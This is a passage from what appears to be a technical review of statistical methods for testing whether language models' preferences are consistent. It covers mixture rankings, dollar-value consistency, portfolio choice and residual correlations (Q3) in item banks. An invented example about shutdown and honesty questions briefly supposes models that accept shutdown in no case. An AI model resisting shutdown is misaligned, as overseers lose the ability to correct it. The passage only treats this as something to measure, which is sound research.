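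Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", meaning persistent errors about particular items. They report that 13.8 per cent of the sets of three that include Denver violate strong transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7 per cent. Elsewhere they put DeepSeek's overall rate on this task at 42 per cent and do not explain the difference, so it is hard to say how unusual Denver is. They attribute the components on the moral and aesthetic tasks to value pluralism instead.

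The researchers attribute several components to confusion on some tasks and to pluralism on others only because they know which questions have a correct answer. The fitted components do not justify this distinction. On average, the models have more components on city populations (2.3) than on jokes (2.0), and OLMo 3 has twice as many on city populations as on the Moral Machine. A model can also be confused about a moral dilemma, for example about who has the green light. So before researchers interpret several components as values, they need evidence that confusion would not explain equally well.

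Earlier work on models as judges suggests that confusion is a common cause of non-transitive judgments. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models decide which of two chatbots had followed an instruction better. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were non-transitive for 4 per cent of the instructions when three chatbots differed clearly in ability, and for 8.5 per cent when the three were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments were non-transitive for 21 to 23 per cent, however much the chatbots differed. The researchers suspect that it couldn't tell good answers from bad and fell back on biases such as favouring an answer for its position. Competing values would not obviously explain why the weaker judge was non-transitive so much more often.

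The results for Denver may not even require several orderings. Each component of the mixture is a complete ranking of 50 cities, so if DeepSeek is inconsistent only about Denver, the mixture needs an extra ranking just to move one city. A Thurstonian scale could instead give Denver a large variance. Under the mixture, if Denver were third in 40 per cent of choices and 41st in the rest, it would beat every city between those places about 40 per cent of the time, whatever that city's size. On a Thurstonian scale with normally distributed noise, its win rate would rise steadily as its opponents got smaller. The choices the researchers have already collected could show which account is closer to the truth.

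### Predicting pairs the model has not seen

A mixture of five components has 254 free parameters, compared with 49 for one Bradley-Terry scale, so it will fit the data better even if the components are meaningless. Chawla and colleagues therefore compare how well plain Bradley-Terry, Bradley-Terry with a coin toss, and the mixture predict held-out data. They divide the pairs into five groups, fit each model on four, and predict the choice rates in the fifth.

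The mixture predicted at least as well as the others in most cases, and its lead was largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives. This is the study's best evidence. A bias towards certain letters, for instance, could not easily produce this result, because random letters on one pair give no information about the rates on another.

On jokes and city populations, the mixture's advantage was small or absent. Chawla and colleagues explain that there was little to gain because these data contain close to one ordering. But in their own fits, five of the seven models have more than one component on jokes, and OLMo 3 has 4.86 effective components on city populations. Components that do not improve predictions for new pairs may only reflect chance patterns in the pairs used to fit them.

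Even where the mixture clearly wins, it has been compared only with scales that assume equal noise for every option. The comparison left out a Thurstonian scale with a separate variance for each option, which has 98 free parameters, fewer than half as many as the mixture. This scale is a serious alternative because its noisy scores produce a new ranking for each choice, much as a mixture does. If option C has far more noise than A and B, it will rank first in some choices and last in others, while A and B usually keep their order. Software that looks for several orderings can therefore find them in data from one noisy scale. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to fit both models to the same pairs and compare how well they predict the remaining pairs.

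### Can the software recover the components?

Another problem with a mixture of Bradley-Terry scales is that different sets of components may imply the same choice rates. Fang and colleagues report that researchers have constructed cases in which even unlimited data could not determine the components. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that with two components and at least five options, random parameters have zero probability of producing such a case. Much remains unproved for mixtures of three or more components, which many of the models here appear to have.

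Chawla and colleagues checked their software on simulated data with known components. They report faithful recovery for up to four components and worse recovery for five, although they simulated only one, two, three and five. With five, the software recovered the order of the scores but not always their values, and it underestimated the noise. It also did worse when there were many components with similar scores, or when coin tosses dominated.

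This matters most for the highest counts. DeepSeek's 4.89 on the Moral Machine and OLMo 3's 4.86 on city populations are close to the maximum of five, so the true number could be higher, or there may be no definite number. If a model's concern for young people varied continuously from one answer to the next, the software would have to approximate that range with five separate rankings. The published interval for DeepSeek is narrow, from 4.86 to 4.91, but it reflects only uncertainty about the weights, assuming the five-component model is correct.

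All the simulated data also came from the mixture model itself, so the check shows only that the software can find components that exist. It might also find components that don't exist when the data come from one scale with unequal or correlated noise. This would be easy to test by simulating data from such a scale.

Poorly determined components would also affect the comparisons between models. Chawla and colleagues report that DeepSeek and GPT-OSS have dissimilar overall rankings on the Moral Machine but some similar components, and conclude that averages can hide values that models share. Two models with up to five components each have up to 25 possible matches. Among 25 unrelated pairs of rankings of 50 options, the highest correlation would typically be close to 0.3 by chance, so a single match is weak evidence of shared values unless its correlation is much higher.

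### Why the moral-vignette study rejected mixtures

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions, because the researchers asked different questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tested whether some mixture of rankings could reproduce all 21 probabilities in a choice set. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture predicts better than one Bradley-Terry scale. A mixture can predict better and still be wrong, and they did not test whether it fits well enough to be true.

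The noise in their components doesn't make their model more flexible in this respect, because Bradley-Terry scores with their noise are equivalent to a mixture of rankings, and a coin toss is equivalent to drawing a ranking at random. Any rates that their mixture reproduces would therefore pass the other study's test, and their mixture cannot fit a choice set that the test rejects by a wide margin.

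Several differences in design could explain why mixtures did so much better in one study. A test on exact probabilities counts even tiny violations, which barely affect a comparison of prediction errors. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over eight combinations of prompt and order, although they kept both fixed for the deficit test. Some components may therefore reflect contexts. For example, a model that ranks jokes one way as a comedian and another way without a role would appear to have two orderings. Wasson and colleagues kept the two orders separate, and far more of their models passed once they averaged over them.

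Reasoning may also matter. Wasson and colleagues switched it off, while DeepSeek-R1, for example, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Random variation early in that text could lead the model to consider age on one occasion and legal behaviour on another, and to choose accordingly. Its choices would then reflect a real mixture of considerations, which a first-token probability could not capture. But Qwen 2.5, which answers directly, has about three components on the Moral Machine and more than four on half-lives, so reasoning cannot be the whole explanation.

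The models, options and numbers of options differ too. Researchers could remove that difference by running the moral-vignette test on the sampled choices among seven Moral Machine characters, allowing for sampling error and keeping prompt and order fixed. The reverse would be harder because seven options provide only 21 rates, and three noisy components already have 23 free parameters.

### How to validate a component

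Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their components lack independent validation and suggest looking for them in reasoning traces or internal activations. A researcher could sort a reasoning model's traces by the consideration they mention, such as age or status, without looking at the final choices. If the components are real, the choices that accompany traces about age should follow the vulnerability-protective ranking, including on pairs not used in the sorting. A stronger test would replace the opening of a trace about age with one about status and check whether the choice changes as the other component predicts.

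Work on personas suggests what evidence from activations might look like. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a predictor that estimates a model's fitted utility for a task from the model's activations. The predictor scores harmful tasks below benign ones, but the order reverses when the model plays an evil persona. The researchers chose the persona, so they knew when the preferences should change. For a latent ordering, they would have to predict from the activations alone which component was about to determine the choice.

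This can work only if the activations differ from one sample to the next. When a model answers directly, the same prompt produces essentially the same activations every time, and the only randomness comes from the software drawing the answer. No hidden state can therefore have selected an ordering before the draw. For a fixed prompt, a mixture can summarize such a model's choice rates but cannot describe how the model arrives at each answer.

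Researchers could also collect several choices that should come from the same component. Zhang and colleagues explain that this makes mixtures much easier to identify, because separate comparisons don't show which choices belong together. A model could compare several pairs of pedestrians in a single reply. If some replies use the status-protective ranking, those that save the executive over the child should also be more likely to save the doctor over the pregnant woman. An earlier answer might influence a later one simply because the model keeps its answers consistent, so researchers would need to vary the order of the questions and run the same test on city sizes.

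## Prices and portfolios: when the order holds but the amounts disagree

A chooser can rank options consistently and still give contradictory answers about how much better one option is than another. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested language models for such contradictions. One used dollar amounts the models gave, and the other used the odds that a model would choose one investment over another. Both found far more disagreement about amounts than about order.

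### Scores and what they leave over

Suppose three flights differ only in length. A is an hour shorter than B, and B is an hour shorter than C. A model estimates that a traveller would pay 10 dollars more for A than for B, 10 more for B than for C, and 14 more for A than for C. The order is transitive, yet no set of prices fits all three estimates, because the first two imply that A is worth 20 dollars more than C.

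The best-fitting scores minimize the sum of squared errors. When the data cover every pair equally, each option's score is the sum of its leads over the others, divided by the number of options. A's score is (10 + 14)/3 = 8, B's is (−10 + 10)/3 = 0, and C's is −8.

| Pair | Answer | Given by the scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| B over C | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| A over C | 14 | 16 | −2 |

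A leftover of −2 for A over C is the same as a lead of 2 for C over A, so the leftovers form a cycle in which A leads B by 2, B leads C by 2, and C leads A by 2. These leftovers are the cyclic part of the answers. Singh and Davidov (2024) explain in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* that any complete set of pairwise differences splits in exactly one way into a part given by scores and a cyclic part.

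Preferences can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. With the same scores, a cyclic part above 4 dollars would make A's lead over C smaller than A's lead over B, which is the equivalent of violating strong transitivity. C would beat A only if the cyclic part exceeded 16 dollars. At 15 dollars, the model would value A over B at 23 dollars, B over C at 23 dollars, and A over C at only 1 dollar, and a researcher looking for cycles would still find none.

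The same split works for choice rates on the log-odds scale, as Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) show in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. In the earlier rescue-programme example, the larger programme won 70 per cent of the time in all three comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.85. The cyclic part is about 0.28. The scores alone would give 64 per cent for the two neighbouring pairs and 76 per cent for the distant one. Okahara and colleagues also warn that when choices have a cyclic part, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit does not reliably recover the score part, so the fitted ranking may be distorted too.

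A cyclic part is weak evidence of conflicting values, because the answers about the three flights could come from a single rule under which the second hour saved is worth less than the first.

### Are the leftovers just noise?

Answers vary from one request to the next, so something will be left over even when one scale is correct. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, measure the total misfit with

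$$R = \sum_{(i,j)} n_{ij}\,\big(\bar y_{ij} - (\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j)\big)^2,$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of answers about a pair, $\bar y_{ij}$ is the average stated difference, and $\hat\mu_i$ and $\hat\mu_j$ are the fitted scores. With ten answers per pair, the three flights give $R = 10 \times (4 + 4 + 4) = 120$. If repeated answers to one question have a standard deviation of 5 dollars, dividing by the variance gives 4.8. A correct scale would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so this misfit is probably real. If the standard deviation is 10 dollars, the result is 1.2, which noise could easily produce.

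The test works only if the comparisons form closed loops. If the researcher never asks about A and C, scores of 10, 0 and −10 fit the other two answers perfectly, and $R$ is zero whatever the model would have said about the missing pair. Similarly, if a researcher compares 99 options only with one reference option, the 99 answers determine 99 score differences, so the fit is always perfect and provides no evidence for a scale. The number of comparisons that can reveal misfit is the number of pairs compared minus the number of options, plus one. Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 pairs of 500 outcomes, which leaves 8,466 such comparisons.

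Using the amounts makes the test much more sensitive. In a simulation by Singh and Davidov with 30 options and two overlapping cyclic triads, their test detected the misfit 82 per cent of the time. Counting circular triads detected it 8 per cent of the time, barely more than the false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. But the test can still miss a few cyclic options among many that fit the scale. In another simulation, with one cyclic triad among the most frequently compared pairs, it detected the misfit 11 per cent of the time using all pairs and 68 per cent using only pairs with at least ten comparisons. A researcher who suspects a particular group of options should therefore test that group separately.

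### Six models estimate what a traveller would pay

Some software uses a language model to turn a person's description of what they want into numbers, then uses those numbers to choose a flight or a home. This makes sense only if the numbers are consistent with each other. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, using six models and choices of flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

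The researchers gave each model a short description of a user, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority." Each kind of item had three such descriptions. In an item query, the model had to give the most this user would pay for one item, with no price shown. In an offer-pair query, it saw two items with their prices and had to say how much to add to the second price to make the user indifferent between the offers. A negative answer meant the second price had to fall. The researchers wrote 60 item queries and 240 offer-pair queries and sent each one to every model 15 times in separate requests, for a total of 4,500 answers per model.

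To connect the two kinds of query, they assume that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price. Suppose a model says that the user would pay at most 300 dollars for flight X and 420 for flight Y. If X costs 220 and Y costs 360, X leaves the user 80 dollars better off and Y 60. The answer to the offer-pair query should then be −20, because Y has to become 20 dollars cheaper to match X. If the model answers +30 instead, the two methods differ by 50 dollars and favour different flights.

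For each model, kind of item and user description, Ford and colleagues fitted one dollar value per item to all the average answers. They placed no restriction on how the values depend on an item's features. This gave nine tests per model, with a correction for running several tests. Five models failed all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four. The typical error that remained after the best fit varied widely:

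| Items | Remaining error, range over six models | As a share of listed price |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 8 to 18 dollars | 2.1 to 5.0% |
| Apartments (monthly rent) | 38 to 142 dollars | 1.6 to 6.1% |
| Hotels (per night) | 104 to 247 dollars | 18.9 to 44.9% |

The hotel figures are not directly comparable with the others. The hotel rooms differ only in their star rating, and each appears at 100, 550 and 1,000 dollars. Three fitted values therefore have to explain 23 average answers, whereas the flights have 19 values for 38 answers. A half-star room at 1,000 dollars is also so strange that a model might infer something about the room from its price.

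Qwen failed fewer tests, but it was not more consistent, since it had the largest errors of all six models on flights and hotels. Its answers must also have varied more from one request to the next, so noise alone could explain more of the misfit. Some of this noise remains in the table's errors because 15 answers are too few to average it out completely.

### Adding up steps and changing the question

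Two further tests show where the answers disagree. The path test compares a direct answer about two offers with the sum of the answers along a route through a third offer. In the example of the three flights, the direct answer was 14, but the route through B gave 20. The query-type test compares an offer-pair answer with the figure implied by two item queries. A reversal occurs when the two methods favour different offers and both figures are clearly different from zero.

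| Model | Path test: amounts differ (of 96) | Path test: reversals | Query-type test: amounts differ (of 48) | Query-type test: reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 | 4 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 | 1 | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 | 0 | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 2 | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

Changing the type of query produced significantly different amounts in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, but reversed the preference in only 2 to 12.5 per cent. In the path test, the amounts differed in 6 to 69 per cent of comparisons, and the preference reversed in at most 4 per cent. Each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so Qwen's six failures in the path test are about the number expected by chance.

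The hotel comparisons show most clearly that amounts can disagree widely without changing the order. In 37 of the 72 hotel comparisons across all models, the two types of query gave amounts that differed by at least a quarter of the average listed price, even after allowing for sampling error, but only one of the 72 reversed the order. This is partly because the hotel offers were hundreds of dollars apart, so even a large error rarely changed which one was better. Flights had much smaller errors but accounted for 12 of the 19 reversals in the query-type test. Software choosing between two flights whose order reverses could pick a different one depending on which type of query it uses.

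The researchers also split four changes, two in apartment size and two in flight time, into progressively smaller steps. For every model, the sum of the steps was further from the direct answer for the whole change with 8 or 16 steps than with 2. GPT-OSS's average error rose from 8 per cent of the price with 2 steps to 36 per cent with 16. A model would produce this pattern if it offered at least a few dollars for any improvement, however small, or if it valued each extra hour less than the last. Such a model could still rank the options perfectly, since it would always prefer the larger apartment and the shorter flight.

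### Whose preferences, and whose money

Ford and colleagues asked the models to estimate someone else's preferences, so these failures do not show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent. A user who is willing to pay "somewhat more" for a shorter flight has not said how much more, and even a model with perfectly consistent preferences of its own could assume a different amount each time it answers a new question. The researchers also collected no answers from people, so they cannot tell which type of query is closer to what users want, or whether people would contradict themselves as often.

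A perfectly consistent user might fail the test, because the test assumes that a dollar is worth the same however much money the user has left. Suppose a traveller has 900 dollars, and their satisfaction is the square root of the money they have left, plus 10 if they take flight X or 15 if they take flight Y. Staying at home gives 30. The traveller would pay up to 500 dollars for X, since $\sqrt{400} + 10 = 30$, and up to 675 for Y, since $\sqrt{225} + 15 = 30$. The difference is 175 dollars. But if both flights cost 275 dollars, X gives $\sqrt{625} + 10 = 35$. Y would give the same satisfaction at a price of 500, since $\sqrt{400} + 15 = 35$, so the traveller would pay up to 225 dollars more for Y than for X. The two methods differ by 50 dollars, although one utility function describes all of this traveller's choices.

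This effect should be strongest for rent, which takes up a large part of most people's budgets. But relative to price, the errors for apartments were about as large as those for flights. The value of money is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the researchers would need to state the user's budget to rule it out.

### Twelve models choose portfolios

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios according to their own preferences, instead of asking for amounts. They described each portfolio by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first. The researchers read the probability of each letter from the models' internal scores where they could, and otherwise estimated it from repeated answers.

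The models ranked portfolios very consistently. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it every time. When a model preferred the first of three portfolios to the second and the second to the third, it usually also preferred the first to the third. Eleven models did so at least 95.7 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 85.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. These figures average over both orders of presenting each pair.

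Without that averaging, position could matter a great deal. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models gave one letter more than 95 per cent of the probability on average. Position also affected some choices between different portfolios. In the seven open-weight models, it determined the choice in 14 per cent of pairs that required a trade-off between risk and return and in 42 per cent of pairs that the fitted utilities rated as equal, but never when one portfolio was better in both respects. The estimated effect of position on the log-odds was larger with written reasoning in all four models that the researchers tested this way.

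### Adding an option that nobody should want

Buchanan and Foster also tested independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that adding a third option should not change the relative odds of the first two. Suppose a model chooses A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. The researcher then adds C, which has a lower return and a higher risk than either. If C takes 10 per cent of the choices, A should get 54 per cent and B 36 per cent, which keeps the odds at 1.5 to 1. If A and B get 45 per cent each instead, the odds are even and the requirement fails.

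Their index compares the log-odds of A against B before and after the addition:

$$I = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}},$$

where $D$ is the change in the log-odds. In the example, the odds change by a factor of 1.5, so the index is 2/2.5, or 0.8. A score of 1 means no change. The twelve models scored between 0.12 (Gemma 4 31B) and 0.92 (Llama 3.1 8B), and this was one of the two weakest results for most of them, along with the choice between identical portfolios.

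A model can score low and still rank its options in the same order. Gemma's score corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, which could reduce a preference of 99 per cent to 87 per cent, so the model would still clearly favour the same option. The index also tends to give lower scores to models with strong preferences. One more percentage point of expected return, other things being equal, raises the log-odds by about 1.5 in Gemma but only 0.04 in Llama. Llama's preferences are so weak that its odds have little room to change, and a model that always chose at random would score a perfect 1. Ranking models by this index is therefore a poor way to tell which has the most stable preferences.

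A failure also does not rule out a single scale. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to three options requires the odds between A and B to stay constant when C is added. A Thurstonian model does not, because C may take a larger share of one option's choices than of the other's. Checking whether adding C ever raises A's share of all choices would be more informative, because no random utility model with fixed scores and a fixed noise distribution allows that.

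### One model, three exchange rates

The portfolio data also provide an exchange rate between two things a model cares about. Buchanan and Foster fit the utility

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\beta$ measures how much the model dislikes risk. All twelve models had a positive $\beta$. The researchers then repeated the experiment on the open-weight models with two other wordings of the question. Gemma 4's estimate hardly changed, staying between 0.0044 and 0.0050. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0058 with a more neutral one, and 0.00015 when the options appeared as a compact list.

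Llama's choices were at least 97.9 per cent transitive within each of the three versions, so the transitivity test did not detect that the exchange rate had changed by a factor of 60. A change this large also means that the order of some portfolios differs between versions. Take one portfolio with a return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 20, and another with a return of 12 and a standard deviation of 40. The original estimate gives them utilities of about 3.8 and −3.9, so Llama should prefer the safer one. The estimate from the compact list gives 7.9 and 11.7, so Llama should prefer the riskier one.

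The method can recover a stable exchange rate when there is one. Buchanan and Foster trained a copy of Llama to follow a $\beta$ of 0.0045, then estimated $\beta$ as 0.00456 from portfolio pairs not used in training.

### What a stable order can support

If only the order of a model's preferences is stable, scores of 1, 2 and 3 describe three options just as well as scores of 1, 2 and 100. Either set predicts which option the model will choose from any pair, and either is enough to show that two models rank the options differently. The held-out accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues report is evidence about the order.

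The two sets of scores give different results when the size of the gaps matters. Suppose a chooser who maximises expected utility can take either the middle option for certain or an even chance of the best and the worst. The chooser is indifferent under the first set of scores and takes the gamble under the second. Claims that a model cares ten times as much about one thing as about another also depend on the size of the gaps, and so does GPT-4o's estimated exchange rate between American and Japanese lives.

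Researchers can also check whether exchange rates are consistent around a closed loop. If a model treats two units of X as worth one of Y, and three of Y as worth one of Z, it should treat six of X as worth one of Z. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the split into scores and a cyclic part applies unchanged. The rate should also stay the same when researchers ask for it directly, reword the question or change the deployment context. If the direct answer is four units of X instead of six, the model may still reliably prefer a unit of Z to a unit of X. But if another model's rate is five, researchers cannot tell from the data which model values Z more relative to X.

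## Item banks answered by many models: correlations left after one trait is fitted

Most of the tests described so far concern one model at a time. A researcher who puts the same questions to many models can also test whether one score per model, such as its willingness to accept human control, accounts for how their answers differ. If it does, nothing beyond the score links the answers, a property called local independence. Q3, a statistic that the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984, measures any correlations that remain after the score is fitted.

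### Correlating the residuals

The researcher fits one latent trait to the table of answers, which gives every model $m$ an estimated score $\hat\theta_m$. The model's residual on question $i$ is its actual answer minus the answer that the fit predicts at that score. Q3 is the correlation between the residuals on two questions, taken over all the models:

$$d_{mi} = x_{mi} - E(x_i \mid \hat\theta_m), \qquad Q_{3,ij} = \operatorname{corr}(d_i, d_j).$$

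Suppose yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and the fit gives each model in a group a 70 per cent chance of saying yes to each of two questions. A yes leaves a residual of 0.3 and a no leaves −0.7. If only the trait links the two questions, 49 per cent of the group should say yes to both. If 59.5 per cent do, the residuals in this group have a correlation of 0.5.

Even when one trait is enough, Q3 is slightly negative on average, because the score comes from the same answers. In the Rasch model, where every question tracks the trait equally well, the best-fitting score is the one at which the predicted number of yes answers equals the actual number. Each model's residuals therefore add up to zero. If the residuals on $L$ questions all have variance $\sigma^2$ and their average correlation is $\bar\rho$, the variance of their sum must be zero too:

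$$L\sigma^2 + L(L-1)\bar\rho\,\sigma^2 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar\rho = -\frac{1}{L-1}.$$

For a test of L questions, −1/(L − 1) is −0.09 when L is 12 and −0.001 when L is 1,000. Yen suggested correcting for this by adding 1/(L − 1) to each correlation, according to Winsteps' *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*, a manual page for test-analysis software.

### An example with twelve questions

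Suppose several hundred models answer 12 yes-or-no questions about accepting human control. Two are nearly identical: "Would you let your operators shut you down?" and "If your operators decided to switch you off, would you allow it?" Four concern honesty towards operators, such as admitting a mistake or reporting a failed test. The other six cover spending limits, access to files and similar matters. The table gives invented values of Q3 within and between these groups.

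| | Shutdown (2) | Honesty (4) | Other (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Honesty | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| Other | −0.15 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

The near-duplicates produce a single high correlation, while the four honesty questions are all moderately correlated with one another. Yet the average over all 66 pairs is −0.09, exactly what the formula gives for one trait, so neither problem can be detected from the average. Because the residuals add up to zero, positive correlations within a group force negative ones elsewhere, so the −0.22 does not mean that honest models resist other kinds of control.

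A researcher who ignores that the two shutdown questions are near-duplicates counts almost the same answer twice. The scores then look more precise than they are, and the fitted trait shifts towards whatever those two questions measure.

### How large a correlation matters

Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, found published cut-offs ranging from 0.1 to 0.7, with little evidence behind them. They simulated data sets that a single trait fully explains, with 10, 15 or 20 questions and 200 to 1,000 respondents, and recorded the largest Q3 in each. They simulated 10,000 data sets for each of 204 combinations of conditions. The largest Q3 rose with the number of questions and fell with the number of respondents, so no single cut-off suits every test. The gap between the largest Q3 and the average Q3 was more stable. In the conditions they tried, a gap above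 0.2 would indicate dependence between questions, and a gap above 0.3 would be very unlikely without it.

They recommend simulating the critical value for each data set and demonstrate this with teachers' ratings of 566 Danish schoolchildren on nine signs of hyperactivity and impulsivity. The largest Q3, between "Blurts out answers" and "Difficulty awaiting turn", was 0.34, which is 0.46 above the average of −0.12. In data simulated from the fitted one-trait model, the gap between the largest and average Q3 exceeded 0.26 only 5 per cent of the time.

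A researcher who names a pair in advance can use a much lower threshold, because a high value is less likely to arise by chance when testing one pair instead of 36. In the Danish data, a Q3 of about 0.06 would be significant for a pair named in advance, compared with 0.19 for the largest of all the pairs. This matters for preference questions because a researcher who writes two versions of a shutdown question knows beforehand which pair to check.

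In the invented example, the shutdown pair's correlation is 0.59 above the average, so the pair is clearly dependent. The honesty pairs' correlations are 0.29 above it, so those pairs are probably dependent too. But with only 50 models, each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.14, and the largest correlation among 66 unrelated pairs would typically be about 0.3 above the average by chance.

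### Shared wording or a second trait

Researchers cannot tell from a high Q3 alone what caused it. In *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017), a study of a physics test, two questions had a Q3 of 0.51 because one built on the other, a pattern known as item chaining. The researchers merged such pairs into single questions with several score levels, and stressed that a high Q3 does not make a question bad. They could not explain why another question had high Q3 values with several others.

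Chaining can also occur when a language model answers many questions in one request. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as survey respondents, found that when a model chose a rating early on, such as 4 for positive statements, it tended to reuse that rating for similarly worded statements. Overlapping wording also led models to give the same kind of answer on scales meant to measure different things.

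Putting each question in a separate request prevents a model from reusing its earlier answers, but the answer to one question can still imply the answer to another. Christensen and colleagues give the example that anyone who can walk several miles can also walk one. Similarly, a model that would accept a permanent shutdown should accept one that lasts an hour. The researcher can combine such a pair into one question, scored 0, 1 or 2.

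Removing one of the near-duplicate shutdown questions eliminates the high correlation whatever its cause, so it fixes the scale but doesn't show why the questions were correlated. Removing one of the honesty questions is more informative, because if the other three remain correlated, the correlation cannot come from a single badly written question.

Rewording the questions can separate the explanations. The researcher could replace one shutdown question with a scenario in which the model must choose between finishing a task and obeying an order to stop. If Q3 drops to the average, the original wording was probably responsible. If it stays high, and further shutdown scenarios join the cluster, the models probably differ in their attitude to shutdown in a way that the general trait misses. The researcher should also reverse some of the honesty questions, so that the honest answer is no. A model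 that tends to say yes to everything would then look honest on some questions and dishonest on others, which would lower the correlations between original and reversed questions.

A third option is to add a group factor, an extra score that affects only the honesty questions:

$$\log\frac{P(x_{mi}=1)}{P(x_{mi}=0)} = a_i\theta_m + c_i g_m - b_i.$$

Here $g_m$ is the model's extra score, independent of $\theta_m$, and $c_i$ is zero for every question outside the honesty group. If one extra trait explains the cluster, the correlations within it should fall to their expected level once the fit includes both scores. This test could fail with four honesty questions, because four values of $c_i$ have to account for six correlations. It would be uninformative for the two shutdown questions, since two values can always account for one positive correlation. Even a successful fit doesn't establish the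 cause, because writing all four questions from one template could also produce the correlations. The evidence would be stronger if the extra score also predicted answers to new honesty questions in a different format.

### Q3 in ability tests and grading

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used answers from thousands of models to calculate Q3 for five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They adjusted Q3 as Christensen and colleagues suggest.

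| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Pairs above 0.20 | Pairs above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 3,467 | 5,600 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| GSM8K | 3,775 | 1,306 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 4,635 | 627 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| ARC | 3,747 | 839 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| WinoGrande | 4,680 | 1,045 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The mean Q3 was between 0.002 and 0.011. Li and colleagues interpret these means and the small shares of high values as evidence that local independence holds reasonably well, and suggest that shared templates or topics explain the exceptions. But the means are weak evidence, because fitting the trait keeps the average close to zero even when some items cluster.

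The shares are more informative, but 1 per cent of pairs can involve many questions. In a bank of 100 questions, a cluster of 10 contains 45 of the 4,950 pairs, or 0.9 per cent. A figure of 1 per cent could therefore come from scattered near-duplicates or from a second trait that affects a tenth of the bank. Chance is unlikely to explain the HellaSwag result, since with 3,467 independent models a Q3 of 0.20 is almost 12 standard errors from zero. Telling duplicates from a second trait would require checking which questions are in the pairs with high Q3 values.

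Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, applied Q3 to grading. A language model wrote 48 responses to each prompt, and a judge model decided whether each response met each criterion in a rubric. The responses serve as the respondents, the criteria as the questions, and response quality as the trait.

To test a pair of criteria, Yazdani and colleagues estimated each response's quality from all the other criteria. This leave-pair-out method avoids the built-in negative bias but introduces a positive one, because a response that is better than its estimated quality will tend to exceed the prediction on both criteria. They therefore simulated ten data sets per prompt in which local independence holds exactly, and analysed them in the same way. The average Q3 was 0.017 to 0.068 in the real data, depending on the data set, and 0.018 to 0.108 in the simulations.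 Comparing the real values with zero would have suggested dependence, even though on average they did not exceed the simulated values.

Among the pairs of criteria with the most similar text, 13.7 to 23.5 per cent had a Q3 above the simulated threshold, compared with 10.3 to 12.2 per cent in the simulated data. Among the pairs with the least similar text, the real and simulated shares were almost equal. This pattern suggests that some criteria are redundant, although criteria that share words often share content as well.

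### What carries over to preferences

No study seems to have applied Q3 to the preferences or values of language models. The calculation would be the same, Q3 would still be biased, and its critical values would still need to be simulated, but the interpretation would change in several ways.

Ability questions have correct answers, so a more able model should do better on all of them, but agreement with a preference statement need not rise steadily with the trait. A model might reject "An AI should accept shutdown unless someone would die" because it accepts shutdown in all cases or because it accepts shutdown in none. A fit that assumes a steady rise will leave correlated residuals among such statements, even if the models differ in only one respect.

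Forced-choice questions can also have correlated residuals because they share an option. If a model favors option A more than the trait predicts, it will choose A unexpectedly often over both B and C, so the residuals on those two questions will be correlated even though their wording is otherwise different. Shared content is usually a nuisance in an ability test, but a researcher studying values may hope to find a cluster of questions about honesty.

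The nearest existing work, on safety behaviour, is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which tested 192 models on eight benchmarks and analysed the structure of the scores for the 134 with complete data. It compared whole benchmarks, not pairs of questions. A single factor explained 47 per cent of the variance and fitted badly, with an approximation error (RMSEA) of 0.32; Li and colleagues class anything above 0.10 as poor. Three factors, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 per cent.

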